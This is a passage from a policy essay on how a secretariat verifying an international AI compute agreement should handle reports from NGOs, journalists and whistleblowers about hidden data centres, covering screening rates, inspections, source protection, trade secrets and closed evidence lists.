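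The duty-to-screen clause makes it harder for the secretariat to ignore a submission without explanation. The NGO submits its images and copies of the permits, and the secretariat has 30 days to decide whether to ask the state about the site. It probably would in this case, since the images and permits agree and the register has no entry for the site. The secretariat can close the case at screening with a written reason, or later if the state gives a convincing reply, such as purchase records for ordinary servers. If the reply is poor, the secretariat can take the case to the council, which may still refuse an inspection.

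Under the accredited-body clause, the secretariat checks only that the NGO's question is in proper form and does not have to agree with the NGO. The country must answer within about 12 days of the NGO's filing instead of about 40. The NGO's role ends when the country replies. The secretariat then assesses the reply, and only the council can send inspectors. The newspaper would probably not want accreditation, because reporters usually avoid taking part in a procedure they cover.

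Moving from an any-source clause to a duty to screen seems more valuable than going further to accreditation. A secretariat that must give reasons will find it difficult to ignore a good report, whoever sent it. Accreditation saves about four weeks and protects against a secretariat that screens too timidly, but governments would find it much harder to accept.

### Why a question needs less evidence than an inspection

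How strict the screen should be depends partly on how many submissions arrive and how many are true. Nobody knows either number yet, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose that the secretariat receives 400 submissions a year, 20 of which describe real violations, and that its screen passes 80% of the true submissions and 10% of the false ones.

| Hypothetical year | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
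| Submissions | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Questions after the screen | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Cases still open after the country answers | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The secretariat would send 54 questions, about one a week, and 16 of them (about 30%) would be based on true reports, compared with 5% of the original submissions. The screen would also reject four true reports. Most of the questions would go to innocent countries even though the screen is fairly accurate, because false submissions far outnumber true ones.

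This result is acceptable for a letter, because an innocent government loses some of its officials' time and can usually clear the matter up with a few documents. Many of the false reports would be honest mistakes. For example, Epoch AI's analysts once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin could draw 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

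The same success rate would be unacceptable for inspections. Suppose all 54 questions concerned a single country with many data centres, and each led straight to an inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps inspections at 20 per country per year, so inspectors would reach the cap by about mid-May, and around 14 of their visits would be to innocent sites. If the questions concerned many countries, the cap might never apply, but 38 governments or companies would still have opened their buildings to foreign inspectors unnecessarily.

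The country's answer can filter the cases further. The table's last row shows the result if the answers clear up 34 of the 38 false alarms but also wrongly clear two of the 16 real violators. The council would then have 18 cases to consider, 14 of them involving real violators, and it could inspect every site without exceeding the cap even if all of them were in one country.

An agreement could therefore allow the secretariat to question a country whenever it has a specific reason to ask. It could allow an inspection only if the country's answer leaves credible information unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar progression for ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a closer investigation of the suspicious site and then to more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the verifiers could demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI chips until they had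 an answer. A shutdown could be very expensive, so demanding one would require much stronger evidence than asking a question.

Asking first warns a guilty country. A government could hardly move 50,000 chips in ten days without anyone noticing, but it could delete records or hide a few dozen chips. The council should therefore be able to skip the question in urgent cases, as the IAEA can under the Additional Protocol.

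### Objections and replies

Governments may object that they make promises to each other, not to foreign pressure groups. This sovereignty argument is weak against the any-source and duty-to-screen clauses, because the question comes from a secretariat that the country agreed to when it joined. It is stronger against the accredited-body clause, under which a private organisation could oblige a ministry to reply. Legally, the country would have consented to that too, as members of the Aarhus Convention have done for environmental complaints, but this may not persuade governments to sign. A veto over the technical body's decisions, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would also defeat the clause, because the accused government could block a question addressed to it. Negotiators would have to exempt the forwarding of questions from any veto.

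An intelligence service could also plant evidence by altering an image, inventing a technician or feeding a true but selective story to an NGO that does not know where the story came from. The secretariat could guard against this by requiring original files, ordering a new image from a different company and checking the permits with the office that issued them. It should also find out whether two reports share a source, as the NGO's and the newspaper's would if both relied on the technician. Baker and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers only when somebody can confirm their allegations independently, which would remove one motive for making them up. A skilful forgery might still get through, but at first it would lead only to a question, and the accused country would have a chance to expose it.

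Because press freedom is uneven, open countries would face more questions, just as they face more environmental complaints. A journalist can fly a drone over a data centre in New Jersey and publish the pictures, but could be imprisoned for the same flight elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's researchers include smaller sites abroad to make coverage more balanced, but they depend on permits, which are published more widely in some places than in others.

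Satellites reduce this imbalance only somewhat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, uses satellite images, company disclosures and other sources to estimate that a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and a capacity of 170 megawatts. This shows that outsiders can measure a known site in a country with a controlled press, but not that they could find a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better suited to following the construction of data centres than to discovering them. Epoch AI found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after a newspaper had reported that the company had data centres there.

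Openness also varies within countries. Simon (2026), *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, found that Texas state regulators let data centres start up new sources of pollution without public notice. An NGO might find fewer useful permits there than in other American states.

To make scrutiny more even, the secretariat should spend more of its satellite-image budget on countries that produce few outside reports, and it should never treat an absence of reports as a sign of compliance. Scrutiny would still be unequal, but excluding outside information would not make it equal either, because governments would then depend more on their intelligence services, which also watch some countries much more closely than others.

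Companies will worry about trade secrets. The number of chips in a building can reveal a firm's plans, and the customer's identity may be confidential. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' arrangements for renting computing power at a given site are often secret. A competitor might pay an NGO to file a report in the hope of learning something from the answer.

The secretariat can limit this danger by asking narrow questions. It needs to know whether the hall holds more than the permitted number of AI chips, but usually not who rents them. The reply would go to the secretariat, and the NGO would learn at most whether the case was still open. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China receive everything the technical body receives, which would undermine this protection. A company in a third country would know that its answer was going to two governments whose own firms compete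 with it. The agreement would need an exception for commercial details irrelevant to compliance.

Overload could become a serious problem because AI can write plausible reports very cheaply. If the hypothetical secretariat received 4,000 submissions instead of 400, with the same 20 true ones, the same screen would produce 414 questions, of which only 16, or about 4%, would be sound. Governments would soon stop taking the questions seriously.

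The secretariat could require every submission to include the original files and to name a place, a date and the rule the country has allegedly broken. It could dismiss submissions that don't meet these requirements with a one-line reason, treat copies of one report as a single submission, and deal with the largest suspected sites first. If submissions still grew tenfold, it would have to screen more strictly and would miss more real violations. The accredited-body clause is less vulnerable to such growth because few organisations would have the right to file a question, but the secretariat would still have a duty to screen everyone else's reports.

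Retaliation against sources is the most serious objection, because the harm may be impossible to undo. Perhaps only 30 people know what is in the hall. If the secretariat's letter mentioned the position of the racks or the month in which the chips arrived, the government might work out who had talked. The secretariat should therefore base its question on the images and permits wherever it can, and use the technician's account only to decide whether to ask. An illustrative rule might read:

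> *Illustrative:* The Secretariat shall not give any Party information that could identify a source, unless the source has agreed. This rule prevails over any duty to share information.

The last sentence would settle a conflict that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves open. The agreement should also protect people who, like the technician, speak to journalists.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to let employees talk to verifiers without revealing who did. A company would regularly send its relevant staff to a building the verifiers control, and every visit would last the same time. This could work well for companies that have declared their data centres. It would do much less for staff at a secret data centre, since a government that is hiding the site will not send them to meet the verifiers. Those staff would still depend on anonymous channels, asylum and the discretion of the people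 they trusted.

Governments could also turn verification against their own citizens. Scher warns that some methods of checking AI research could serve political repression or excessive surveillance, though he thinks whistleblowing carries little risk of this kind. With non-state information, the danger would come mainly from the government's response. For example, a government might use a question from the secretariat as an excuse to search journalists' phones. The agreement could treat such a search as a breach in its own right. That rule would be hard to enforce, and in some countries the secretariat may have to drop a good lead because following it would put somebody in prison.

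### Whether a closed list would suit AI

Instead of choosing among these clauses, negotiators could list the only kinds of information that may support an inspection, as the test-ban treaty does. Governments would then know in advance what others can use against them, and nobody could demand an inspection because of a rumour.

The test-ban treaty can rely on such a list because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Baker and colleagues compare the resources AI development needs and find that only some have a large physical footprint.

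| Resource | Physical footprint | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in data centres | Relatively large | Images, delivery records, staff |
| Electricity | Relatively large | Power lines, permits, grid data |
| Researchers and engineers | Medium | Interviews, employment records |
| Training data | Small | Staff, documents |
| Algorithms | Small | Staff, code, publications |

The footprints come from Baker and colleagues, and the sources in the last column are illustrative. A list limited to physical signals would cover the top two rows fairly well but barely cover the bottom two. A list that left out human sources would exclude whistleblowers, whom Scher ranks first for finding covert projects.

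The list would cause trouble even in the data-centre case. It would presumably admit the satellite images and perhaps the power permits, but not the technician's account. The council would then have good evidence of a large building with a lot of electricity, but none of AI chips. A government could reply that the building housed ordinary servers, and nobody could cite the technician, the one person who had seen inside.

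Some useful signs of a violation are also difficult to define tightly enough for a closed list in a treaty. One is a sharp improvement in a country's AI models when the agreement restricts both research and computing power. Scher points out that such a gain can show a need to investigate but cannot prove a violation, because tests of AI models are unreliable and nobody can predict precisely what a given amount of training will produce. Baker and colleagues write that news reports might also reveal the economic, scientific or military effects of a forbidden system, though perhaps only after it had done harm. A secretariat ought to be able to ask about either sign, even if the treaty does not list it.

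A list would also go out of date. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at spreading AI training over many smaller sites, which are harder to see from above. If governments listed satellite images and power data because these worked well at the time of signing, they might have to amend the list within a few years. A country that had learned to hide from those methods would have reason to block the amendment.

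A closed list could suit a much narrower agreement. Baker and colleagues explain that if governments only limited how many AI chips each country may own, verifiers would only have to check the declared numbers and make sure there were no large hidden sites, without knowing how the chips were used. Images, power records, customs data and chip makers' sales records might be enough, at least while violations required big buildings.

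For an agreement that also restricts research or the use of chips, a rule about corroboration would work better than a list of sources. It could admit any kind of information but require at least two independent sources before an inspection, one of which other governments could check. The data-centre case would meet this requirement, since the images and the permits come from different places and anyone can examine both. A lone engineer's report of a small secret laboratory would need support from a document, a payment or a second witness before it could lead to an inspection. In the meantime, the secretariat could still ask her government about it, if it could do so without identifying her.
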